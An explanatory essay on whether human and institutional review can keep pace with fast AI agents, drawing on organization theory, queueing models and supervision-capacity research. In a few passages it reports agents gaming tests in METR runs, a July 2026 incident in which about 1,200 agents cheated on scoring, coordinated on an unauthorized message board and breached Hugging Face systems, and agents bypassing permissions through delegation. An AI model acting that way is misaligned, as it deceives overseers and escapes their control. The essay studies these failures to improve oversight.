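# Can institutional oversight keep pace with AI agents working at machine speed?

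## What it means for oversight to keep pace

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers. Companies and public bodies now give agents work that employees used to do, but people in those institutions are still responsible for the results. One employee can run several agents at once, and the agents work faster than the employee and continue after the employee goes home. Oversight keeps pace if the responsible people can still find harmful or mistaken actions among all the others early enough to do something about them. Signed approval forms are not enough to show that they can.

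Institutions differ in how much control they have over the agents whose work they oversee. Companies that use agents, AI laboratories that build them, and government agencies whose own staff run them control the agents directly and can make them wait. Regulators, stock exchanges, and scientific bodies such as journals and conferences mostly have to check filings, orders and manuscripts that other people's agents helped produce. They can limit what they accept, but they have little control over how fast submissions arrive.

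### Oversight, review and escalation

Researchers define oversight in slightly different ways. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate. An institution must assign people to it and train them, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. In this account, overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Software may help them, but the definition requires human overseers.

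Review is the check of a particular action or batch of actions against some standard. An approval gate is a point at which an agent must stop until a person permits the next action. Escalation means passing a proposed or completed action to a human for a decision. An agent might escalate when it meets an exception, a case that no existing rule settles. A gate stops the agent every time, whereas escalation relies on the agent, a filter or a junior employee to pick out the right cases, and any of them can miss one.

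People can review an agent's action before, during or after it happens. Suppose a company's agent maintains a customer database. With approval beforehand, the agent proposes deleting 4,000 duplicate records and waits until an employee agrees. With supervision during the work, the employee watches the deletions and can stop them. With an audit afterward, the employee reads the log a week later, restores any records that should have been kept and tightens the agent's permissions. Approval can prevent the most harm but causes the most delay. An audit causes no delay, but if a deletion is permanent, it can only help prevent future mistakes.

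Researchers draw similar distinctions, based on when oversight happens and who does it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes human involvement when a system is designed, while it runs and when its failures are later inspected, and notes that "oversight" in its narrower sense usually means involvement at run time. Gaube and colleagues divide the work by role. In their hospital example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer provides what they call systemic oversight by watching for a decline in the model's accuracy across many patients and eventually retraining it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. The radiologist has to act before anyone treats the patient, while the designer can work from data gathered over days or weeks. A hospital could therefore be good at spotting slow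 deterioration and still miss individual errors, or the reverse.

### Volume and tempo

An institution can run out of reviewing hours. Suppose an office manager checks expense claims at ten minutes each, or 48 in an eight-hour day. If staff submit 60 a day, 12 are left over each evening, and after twenty working days 240 claims are waiting, which is a full week's work. She can let the pile grow, read faster, or check only a sample. Most of the errors she finds late will still be correctable.

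Suppose a clerk is about to email a confidential price list to the wrong customer. An idle colleague would spot the mistake within a minute, but the message goes out in a second. There is no queue, and a second idle colleague would make no difference.

The expense claims are a problem of volume, or how many actions need review, while the email is a problem of tempo, or how soon an action takes effect compared with how long its review takes. The same action can therefore be slow for one reviewer and fast for another. If a company uses agents to change its product every week, an engineer whose code review takes an hour has plenty of time, but a regulator whose inquiry takes six months will finish months after customers stopped using the version it studied.

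Tempo and volume problems also have different remedies, which interfere with each other. An approval gate solves the tempo problem because no action takes effect until someone has reviewed it. But the held actions form a queue, which creates a volume problem, and removing the gate to clear the queue brings back the tempo problem. Making actions reversible partly avoids this trade-off. For example, a mail program that holds each message for thirty seconds gives a clerk a chance to catch an error without requiring anyone to read every email.

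### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, provide a vocabulary for the shortfall. Their subject is the automation of research and development inside AI companies, but the definitions work for other institutions. They say that an actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve it, and includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. The gap is then:

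oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is not in the formula because an institution can have capacity and leave it unused. Chan and colleagues name financial cost and negligence as causes. Suppose the agents in one department create 100 hours of checking a week. The staff could do 80 hours, but a deadline is close and they do 50, which leaves a gap of 50 hours. New reviewers could cover 20 of those hours, and the other 30 depend on what management asks the existing staff to do.

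Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from a reviewer who cannot follow the code may be worth nothing. Review demand and review capacity express the same ideas in a form that is easier to count. Review demand is the amount of checking that agents' actions require in a given period, and review capacity is the amount an institution can do in that period at an acceptable quality.

Demand for oversight is hard to determine because oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much of either to accept for more safety. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by looking only at changes in demand. This is sensible, but it makes their framework better suited to showing that a gap has widened than to measuring how large it is.

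Automating research could widen the gap between the oversight needed and the capacity to provide it. Automated researchers work faster than people, so they produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. Their results may be harder to understand, and faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision. Oversight capacity may also shrink if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the close knowledge of a codebase that lets them notice errors.

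Other effects would narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and employers can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better agents may also make fewer mistakes than people. Automation frees researchers' time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues concede that companies could use that time to build more capable systems, which would increase the demand for oversight again. The net effect is an empirical question, and as of March 2026, when Chan and colleagues wrote, little data existed even on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

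### What makes a review count

A click on "approve" shows that somebody clicked. For the click to reduce any risk, the reviewer needs quite a lot, and Gaube and colleagues and Sterz and colleagues largely agree on what:

- information that shows what the agent is doing, and that arrives before the harm does
- time to notice the warning signs and think about them
- the skill to interpret them and to carry out a correction
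- authority to act, including the necessary access rights
- an intervention that still works at the moment of decision

Sterz and colleagues also require that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has the self-control to follow through, neither of which is guaranteed. According to *Secure human oversight of AI*, poor working conditions may erode a reviewer's motivation and attention. One example is approval fatigue, in which attention declines as approval requests accumulate.

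Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. An expert with full authority and a perfect view of the log can do nothing about a payment that nobody can reverse. High volume mainly reduces the time and attention a reviewer can give each action. High tempo removes the chance to intervene, and can do so even when every other condition is met. An institution that keeps a reviewer in place anyway has what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which the reviewer is responsible for the harm but has no means of preventing it. They add that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all where many agents interact.

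### How long agents now work

The usual measure of how large a job an agent can do is its time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

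In March 2025, AI agents could complete tasks that take a person about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a looser figure of about a work week.

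A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can run alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were five times faster, it could start a 27-hour task at noon and finish before six. Its supervisor, who took no part in the task, would then have to check work that would take a person more than three working days.

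On independence, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. The agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Because results vary so much by task, a reviewer has to know what kind of task an agent was given before deciding how closely to check its work.

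How far the METR figures apply to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the internal figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

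METR itself warns that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Faisal also notes that the human times for the new, longer tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in METR's human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore more certain than the 27-hour figure.

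The dispute matters less for oversight than it might seem, because review demand is high either way. If the long horizons hold for some kind of work, each review has to cover days of human-equivalent output. If an agent is reliable only on 15-minute jobs, someone has to check its longer jobs closely, because more of them will be wrong. It matters more whether a program can check the answer. Faisal reports that METR also tested agents on work that calls for judgment, asking them to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Human staff had to score the results and found none of them good enough to use.

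Agents also work faster than their reviewers in METR's routine measurements. To measure one model, METR launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory finish in about a day. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the test, and several people check those runs and decide the final scores. Including restarts for broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR skips some models altogether, citing limited capacity.

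## The information-processing theory of organizations and its four responses to overload

Organizations have long delayed or skipped checks when work arrives faster than they can review it, as METR does when it takes two weeks to review a day's runs or skips a model because it lacks capacity. Jay Galbraith, a scholar of organization design, collected such responses in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974). He treated an organization as a system that carries information to the people who need it for decisions, and worked out what managers can do when those people receive more than they can handle. His examples came from factories and engineering departments, and researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to AI agents.

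### How exceptions overload a hierarchy

Galbraith starts from uncertainty, which he later defined as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. A company that understands a task before starting it can plan almost all of it. Otherwise, employees learn things along the way that force them to change schedules, priorities and budgets, and they have to tell everyone the changes affect. The more uncertain the task, the more information people must exchange while doing it to reach a given level of performance.

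A company that makes industrial pumps might have separate departments for design, purchasing and production. The simplest way to coordinate them is with rules. One rule might let production postpone a job by two days if a part is late. The departments don't need to consult each other as long as whoever wrote the rule foresaw the situation. If a supplier stops making an alloy and no rule applies, they refer the exception to the director above them, who can see how a different alloy would affect the design, cost and delivery date.

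This only works if exceptions are rare. As they become more common, the company can give each department a target and leave the method to its staff. For example, the designers must produce a pump that weighs under 40 kilograms by March, and they contact the director only if they are going to miss the weight or the date. Like rules, targets reduce the need for communication, but somebody has to know enough in advance to set them sensibly.

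Then the company enters a new market with an unfamiliar product. The weight target turns out to be impossible and the delivery dates were guesses. If the departments make 200 decisions a week, the director has four to settle when 2% are exceptions and 20 when 10% are. If she can settle only ten, the other ten wait, or somebody settles them without her. The departments are no busier than before, but their work has become less predictable.

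At this point, Galbraith says, the company can either use slack and self-contained tasks to reduce the amount of information it has to process, or use vertical information systems and lateral relations to increase its capacity to process it.

### Slack

Slack is spare time, money or staff, or a lower performance target. Galbraith's example is the job shop, a workshop that makes goods to order and quotes delivery times long enough to keep its scheduling manageable. If a customer expects the goods in six weeks and the work takes two, a broken machine seldom makes the order late, so nobody has to refer the problem upward. The exceptions that remain are also simpler, because a delay in one department disturbs fewer of the others. But customers wait longer, or the company ties up money in inventory or settles for a worse product. These drawbacks grow with uncertainty, because greater uncertainty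 requires more slack.

With agents, an institution can create slack through rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent takes in a given period, and waiting periods, which delay when an action takes effect. A bank might allow its payment agent 100 payments an hour and hold any payment above $10,000 until the next morning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists similar controls, including limits on how many agents run at once and how many requests they send to other software, and periods when staff can cancel or reverse an action.

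The rate limit reduces the amount of work to review, while the hold gives reviewers more time but doesn't add reviewers. If one employee arrives in the morning to find 300 held payments, most will go out late and unread. Both measures also give up some of the speed the bank bought the agent for, so managers will be tempted to loosen them.

### Self-contained tasks

Suppose the pump company serves farms, mines and shipyards, and one design department handles all their orders. Somebody has to decide whose order comes first, and disputes go to the director. Galbraith's remedy is to reorganize around outputs, so that each customer group has its own designers, buyers and production staff. This removes the disputes over priority, but the company loses some specialization because three small groups can't each keep a full-time corrosion expert busy.

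The closest equivalent for an agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced two features built on sandboxing. The user sets the boundaries once, and the agent then needs to ask less often (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal testing.

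Galbraith gives each group more resources so that it has less reason to consult others, while a sandbox takes access away. An agent will seldom have to ask if the sandbox contains everything it needs, but one that lacks a tool or a data source will either ask constantly or fail at the job, so the boundary has to fit the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. Reid and colleagues point to a larger drawback. Companies often restrict what a system can do to get it through a conventional risk assessment, which leaves mostly narrow, procedural uses.

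Narrow permissions can also fail when agents delegate to each other. For example, an agent that may only read customer records might ask a second agent, which may delete them, to remove a duplicate. If the second agent treats the request as authorized, the first has gotten around its restriction. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that each delegation pass on narrower permissions than the last, and that the system check an agent's authority at every sensitive action as well as at the start of the task.

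### Vertical information systems

A vertical information system consists of tools and staff that condense information and pass it up to decision-makers. If the director of the pump company gets daily instead of monthly reports of late parts, she can revise the whole production plan before each late part reaches her as a separate problem. The company has to pay for the computers and clerks that produce these reports.

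AI makes this kind of capacity much easier to add. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organizational decisions, describes how AI summarizes long material and sorts incoming cases so that managers don't have to screen everything. In agent oversight, log summaries and automated reviewers serve the same functions. Automated reviewers are models or programs that check an agent's actions before a person does, or instead of one. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a model makes many of the approval decisions that users would otherwise make. Reid and colleagues propose that automated policy handle actions that are low-risk and reversible. People would still review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that affect outsiders, or that the system has low confidence about.

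Whoever condenses the information also decides what the boss sees. If an agent makes 900 changes and a summary shows the reviewer ten, she can catch mistakes in those ten but depends on the software for the other 890. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that agents assigned to monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent them. Monitoring is therefore useful only if a person or program can stop the action.

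### Lateral relations

Lateral relations let people in different units decide a matter together instead of referring it up the hierarchy. This moves the decision down to where the information is without reorganizing the departments. Galbraith ordered the forms of lateral relations from simplest to most elaborate, and drew some of his evidence from Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's comparison of firms in three industries. The examples with agents here are illustrations.

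| Form | How it works | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two people who share a problem talk to each other | A product manager and a security engineer agree whether an agent may use a supplier's server |
| Liaison role | One employee regularly carries questions between two departments | The security engineer spends two days a week with the product team |
| Task force | People from several departments work together until they solve a problem | Legal, security and support staff investigate a run of wrong refunds |
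| Team | A permanent group meets about problems that recur | The same departments meet weekly to settle new kinds of exception |
| Integrating role | A full-time coordinator brings departments to agreement | An agent operations manager mediates between product and risk staff |
| Managerial linking role | The coordinator also gains formal power, for example over budgets | The departments need this manager's consent to spend money on agents |
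| Matrix organization | Employees report to two managers | A reviewer answers to both the head of product and the head of risk |

The costs are the time managers spend in meetings and the salaries of the coordinators, and both increase toward the bottom of the table.

Suppose a support team's agent issues refunds, and a central risk office takes two days to decide each disputed one. If the office places a reviewer in the team, she and the support manager can settle most cases within minutes. She also learns which customers complain a lot and which products actually break. But she now shares the team's deadlines and works alongside the people whose agent she may have to stop. Galbraith's managers were trying to solve a shared problem, whereas an overseer sometimes has to block the team's work. A matrix arrangement offers some protection because the risk office still has a say in her career.

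### What happens if an organization chooses none of them

Galbraith hypothesized that these four responses are the only ones available inside an organization. Managers can combine them and should pick whichever is least burdensome in their circumstances. If they pick none, they get slack anyway, because, he argued, performance always falls until the information a task requires equals the information the organization can process. At the pump company, the ten exceptions a week that the director can't settle turn into late deliveries and overspent budgets.

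The claim is partly true by definition, because any decline in performance counts as slack and so no failing organization could be a counterexample. It is still useful as a reason for managers to look for where standards have fallen. Customers complain about a late pump, but they won't complain about a drop in the quality of review, which may be the standard that falls when agents produce more work than reviewers can check.

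*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes this argument about software development. *G* is the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, and *H* is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each decision. Once the ratio of *G* to *H* passes some threshold, she no longer has time to understand what she is approving and relies on signals such as a green mark from the automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review, and it leaves the same approval record as a review in which she understood the decision.

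An engineer who needs half an hour per change can review 16 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 80, she has six minutes for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because checking for a passing result is quicker than reading the code, so she reads even less of it. They see three options: limit the agents' output, make someone responsible for the results of whole batches or systems, or openly accept that the system is acting on its own.

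The paper contains no data, and its argument relies heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that each decision needs its own approval and that the organization favors speed over careful checking. It also asserts that review collapses suddenly at the threshold, but doesn't measure where the threshold is or whether the change is sudden. The engineer could instead read 16 changes properly and approve the other 64 without proper review, or let the queue grow. More tests need not make things worse, because if they reject half of the 80 changes before she sees them, she has 12 minutes for each of the remaining 40. Even so, a full set of approvals doesn't show that the changes were reviewed carefully.

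*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar point using the term "fictional human oversight". It recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes, how often they escalated cases, how good their overrides were and whether they reported near misses.

### Reviewer capacity thresholds

Reid and colleagues propose a control that would force an institution to choose its response openly. It sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. All three are forms of slack in Galbraith's sense, since each accepts slower work, less output or more staff. Under this control, the bank would have slower payments or a larger wage bill instead of worse reviews, and its managers could see which of the two they had accepted.

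Suppose the bank limits each reviewer to 40 high-risk payments a day, and one day the agent proposes 60. The bank could bring in a second reviewer, or let 40 through the gate and stop the agent from proposing more until the other 20 are done. It may not let one reviewer hurry through all 60.

Choosing the number is hard, and Reid and colleagues don't give one. They list things to track: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or override. None of these is enough on its own. A reviewer who approves 30 payments an hour may be careless, or may have had easy cases. So they also recommend inserting actions that the institution already knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. The institution can then compare this with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If the bank's reviewer finds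 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day and 11 of 20 at her normal load, her normal load is too high.

This works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, and the bank can't plant kinds of errors it hasn't thought of. The limit also doesn't cover actions that take effect before anyone reviews them, because they never enter the queue.

### Changing the environment instead

Galbraith briefly acknowledged a fifth response, in which an organization keeps its structure and reduces the uncertainty in its environment, for example by signing long-term contracts or forming coalitions. These moves also have drawbacks, which managers should compare with those of the other four responses.

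This option matters most to institutions that don't control the agents whose work they check. A regulator can't put a company's agent in a sandbox, but it can require filings in a standard form that its software can read. A journal can limit how many manuscripts each author submits. Companies whose agents deal with one another can do something similar by agreement. Reid and colleagues describe shared frameworks that commit participants to common message formats, liability rules and ways to resolve disputes. These frameworks need the consent of other parties, who may prefer things as they are.

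### Matching the response to the problem

Managers still have to decide which response to use and how much of it. Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, base this decision on fit. An organization is effective to the extent that its capacity to process information matches what its work requires, and several structures may match equally well. An institution can therefore have too much oversight as well as too little. A company might need three full-time reviewers for an agent that changes its payroll, but they would be wasted on one that books meeting rooms.

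Fit also depends on the kind of information that is missing. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty from equivocality, or ambiguity. They compare uncertainty to the game of twenty questions, where the players know what to ask and each answer brings them closer to the solution. In an ambiguous situation, people interpret the same events in conflicting ways and don't know what to ask. More data may only add to the confusion, so managers have to talk until they agree on what the problem is.

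Suppose an agent emails 3,000 customers about a service failure an hour before the company's lawyers have established the cause. The support manager and the lawyer could read the same complete log and still disagree about whether the email was good service or a reckless admission of fault. If the company doesn't know how many customers got the email, it faces uncertainty, and a better log will help. Not knowing whether agents should send such emails at all is ambiguity, and the manager and the lawyer need to discuss that face to face.

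Daft and Lengel arranged seven mechanisms from those best at resolving ambiguity to those that mostly supply data or apply answers people have already agreed on. The order is group meetings, integrators (people whose job is to connect departments), direct contact, planning, special reports, formal information systems and rules. The mechanisms can't easily replace one another, because an information system doesn't resolve ambiguity and a meeting is a poor way to distribute large amounts of numerical data. Daft and Lengel called this ordering tentative and said that nobody had tested it.

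If they are right, automation can't fix every overload. An automated reviewer can apply a policy on customer emails to thousands of cases, but people have to agree on the policy first. Reviewers should therefore sort exceptions by kind. If they keep disagreeing about the same sort of action, the company should get them to agree on a policy before it buys better summaries.

### Which parts apply to overseeing agents

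Most researchers who apply this theory to AI have studied how agents coordinate their own work. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares an agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, to a human manager's limited attention. It concludes that designers should make groups of agents reliable by structuring them to control what each agent sees. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, use the theory to explain why an agent may do a task well in isolation but badly inside a company, where it has to find information and get approvals. The theory applies less directly to the separate question of whether people can oversee the agents.

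Galbraith's hierarchy becomes overloaded because work becomes less predictable, but agents can also overload it with routine work. The director of the pump company had four exceptions when 2% of 200 decisions needed her. If agents make 20,000 decisions a week and only 0.1% need her, she has 20, as many as she had in the unfamiliar market. This overload may be easier to remedy, because rules handle routine actions best, and software can apply them and leave her the rest. The remedy fails for work that is easy to do but hard to verify, where *Law at the Speed of AI*, drawing on work by Zhu and colleagues, finds human oversight hardest to scale.

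In the theory, people also notice exceptions when they occur. A production manager knows that a part is missing and goes to the director. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays it twice may give no sign of a problem, in which case no rule will send the payment to a person. Overseers therefore have to examine some actions that nobody has flagged, and the number of escalations will understate how much review is needed. Slack in the form of a longer delivery time prevents an exception, since the order is no longer late, but slack before a wrong payment helps only if somebody uses the time to check it.

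The theory has even less to offer against misconduct. Galbraith assumes that employees will pass on what they know if they have a good channel for it. In *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design* (1987), Crowston conceded that his information-processing models had no particular advantage for analyzing power or opportunism. Barres and colleagues treat incentives and authority separately from information, and they describe an incident in July 2026 that shows why this is necessary. About 1,200 agents tried to cheat on their scoring and organized the attempt on an unauthorized message board, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents already had excellent lateral relations, and better communication among them would have made the misconduct worse.

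Protection against misconduct has to come from other traditions, such as auditing and security. Reid and colleagues think that several practices from human organizations carry over to agents, including giving each role the fewest permissions it needs, keeping audit trails, and making sure nobody can both start and approve an important action. The threat of dismissal doesn't carry over. Separating duties between two agents is also a weaker check than separating them between two independent people, because the agents may share a flaw. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

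Speed affects the four responses unequally. In Galbraith's companies an exception could usually wait for a decision, though the delay had drawbacks. Waiting periods and sandboxes still work when an agent acts in a second, because the institution sets them up beforehand. Summaries and lateral relations help only if people can act on them before the harm occurs. A reviewer who sits with the support team and answers in ten minutes is far better than a central office that takes two days, but she still can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

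## Mathematical models of when review falls behind

Galbraith's theory explains why exceptions overload a hierarchy, but not how many it takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate that number if the institution knows how many cases arrive and how long each takes. Researchers have also modeled fatigue, attention and the cost of checking. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, so the models are better at showing which quantities matter than at predicting when a particular institution will fail.

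### The volume condition

Reviewers can keep up only if less work arrives each day than they can do:

actions per day × share escalated × hours per review < reviewer hours per day

Suppose ten reviewers each have six productive hours a day and spend five minutes on a case. Together they can handle 720 cases a day. If the institution's agents take 100,000 actions a day, it can escalate at most 0.72% of them. To review every action, it would need about 1,390 reviewers.

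The 0.72% has to cover false alarms as well as real problems. A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions would send the team almost 1,000 cases a day, more than it can read even if no agent does anything wrong. Improving the filter may therefore help more than hiring more reviewers.

A team that plans for exactly 720 cases also has no spare capacity for busy days. At 80% utilization, it would review 576 cases, or about 0.58% of the agents' actions.

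### Waiting times near the limit

Utilization (ρ) is the amount of work arriving divided by the amount the team can handle. In the standard model of a single queue, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1−ρ), which is 4 at 80% utilization and 19 at 95%. Increasing the workload by less than a fifth therefore makes the wait almost five times as long. At 100% utilization or more, the queue keeps growing.

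Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a fuller version of this formula to people who review AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

Here *c*² measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes the same time, and 1 under a common textbook assumption in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. Variation matters because one long review delays every review queued behind it.

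The formula treats the reviewers as a single server. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a system for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses the standard Erlang C formula for several reviewers who share a queue. The table applies both formulas to the example, with an average review time of five minutes and *c*² equal to 1.

| Utilization | Cases a day for the team | ρ/(1−ρ) | Average wait, one reviewer alone | Average wait, ten sharing a queue |
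|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 576 | 4 | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 648 | 9 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 684 | 19 | 95 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sharing a queue shortens the wait because each case goes to whoever is free first. The wait still rises steeply near capacity, and the average wait for one of the ten reviewers grows eightfold as their workload rises from 80% to 95% of capacity.

Both formulas assume that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate while the reviewers are at work. Agents also work at night. If the 576 cases arrive evenly over 24 hours and all ten reviewers work the same six-hour shift, 432 cases will be waiting when the shift starts, the oldest of them for 18 hours. The reviewers will need four and a half hours to catch up.

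### What a long queue does to the reviews

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the human time an AI-assisted task takes is the time spent reviewing it plus the time spent repairing any error that gets past the review. In one of their examples, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. With an AI draft, the review takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts have errors that get past it, and each of those drafts takes more than two hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary far more.

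AI assistance saves time on average, but it can make the queue longer. When the manual team is busy half the time, its tasks wait about 33 minutes, while AI-assisted tasks wait about 42. AI assistance shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time, because the time saved then reduces the wait more than the added unpredictability increases it.

AI can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only within limits. A team that has ten hours a day and receives 11 of these one-hour tasks daily must route at least 61% of them through AI to keep up. With 12 tasks a day, the team would fall behind even if it routed all of them through AI, because they would take 10.2 hours.

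Congestion also changes how carefully people check. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer forms a rough impression of each draft's risk and weighs the benefit of catching an error against the delay to everything else in the queue. She then reads a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κ*K*)

where θ is the cost of using her time, κ is how quickly reviewing removes errors and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. As the queue grows, θ rises and she skips more drafts. In one simulation, a shift toward riskier drafts raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so she would pass a draft with a three-in-ten chance of error without reading it.

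Romanchuk and Bondar described a similar collapse into ritual review, but here the reviewer is acting sensibly given her incentives, which suggests changing them as a remedy. If the institution holds her accountable for slow decisions more than for bad ones, she will skim. If it accepts delay or penalizes missed errors heavily enough, the threshold for careful review falls.

### The tempo condition

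Review can also fail when there is no queue. Besanson compares the expected wait for a reviewer with an action's reversibility window, the time in which somebody can still undo it without mounting costs. Escalation fails if the wait exceeds the window, even when reviewer utilization is well below 100%.

The wait is only part of the delay, so a fuller condition would be:

time to notice + wait for a reviewer + review time + time to intervene < time until the harm is permanent

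Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details, and two minutes later a payment goes to the new account. A reviewer who starts immediately needs five minutes, so even at 0% utilization the team finishes its review too late to stop the payment. If the agent acts every three seconds, it will take 100 more actions before she decides, and some of them may depend on the first.

An approval gate avoids this by holding the action, but held work usually has a deadline. In one of Besanson's examples, purchase orders of €50,000 or more go to procurement managers, and the system denies any order that nobody has ruled on within ten minutes. Besanson requires such a default because automatically approving overdue cases would remove oversight when the queue is longest. An institution can also add reviewers, escalate earlier or block that kind of action.

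Besanson's test uses the average wait, which can be misleading. At 95% utilization, orders in the ten-reviewer example wait about eight minutes on average, which would pass the test for a ten-minute window. Yet about 30% of the orders would wait more than ten minutes before anyone opened them, compared with less than 1% at 80% utilization. (Denied orders leave the queue, which would lower the 30% somewhat.) Limiting the share of cases that miss the deadline would be safer. Managers who see the system cancel a large share of their orders on busy days will be tempted to change the default to approval.

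### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have studied a related question for more than twenty years: how many robots can one operator run? Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the answer fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. If a coding agent works usefully for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can handle, is ten, because the person can give each agent three minutes every half hour.

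That schedule keeps the person busy every minute. It assumes that the agents are alike and independent, switching between them takes no time, and no two need help at once. If the times instead vary at random around the same averages, the standard formula for machines that share one repairer gives a wait of about six minutes each time an agent needs help. The person is still idle 17% of the time because the requests come in clusters.

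Olsen and Goodrich knew that the formula was incomplete. More robots mean more for the operator to remember, so interaction takes longer as the team grows. Operators who don't trust a robot step in sooner. Neglect time can also increase just because a robot drives more slowly and so takes longer to get stuck. Similarly, an agent that works at half speed can be left alone for twice as long. One person can then oversee more agents, but the larger team gets hardly any more done.

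Interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is spent thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and the robots' activity time and used the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

Later research mostly found the basic formula too optimistic. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added to the formula the time that simulated drones spend waiting while the operator deals with others, reorients herself or fails to notice that they need help. This reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because of the failure to notice. The number still dropped by 36% under management by exception, where the system is highly automated and the operator steps in only when something unusual happens.

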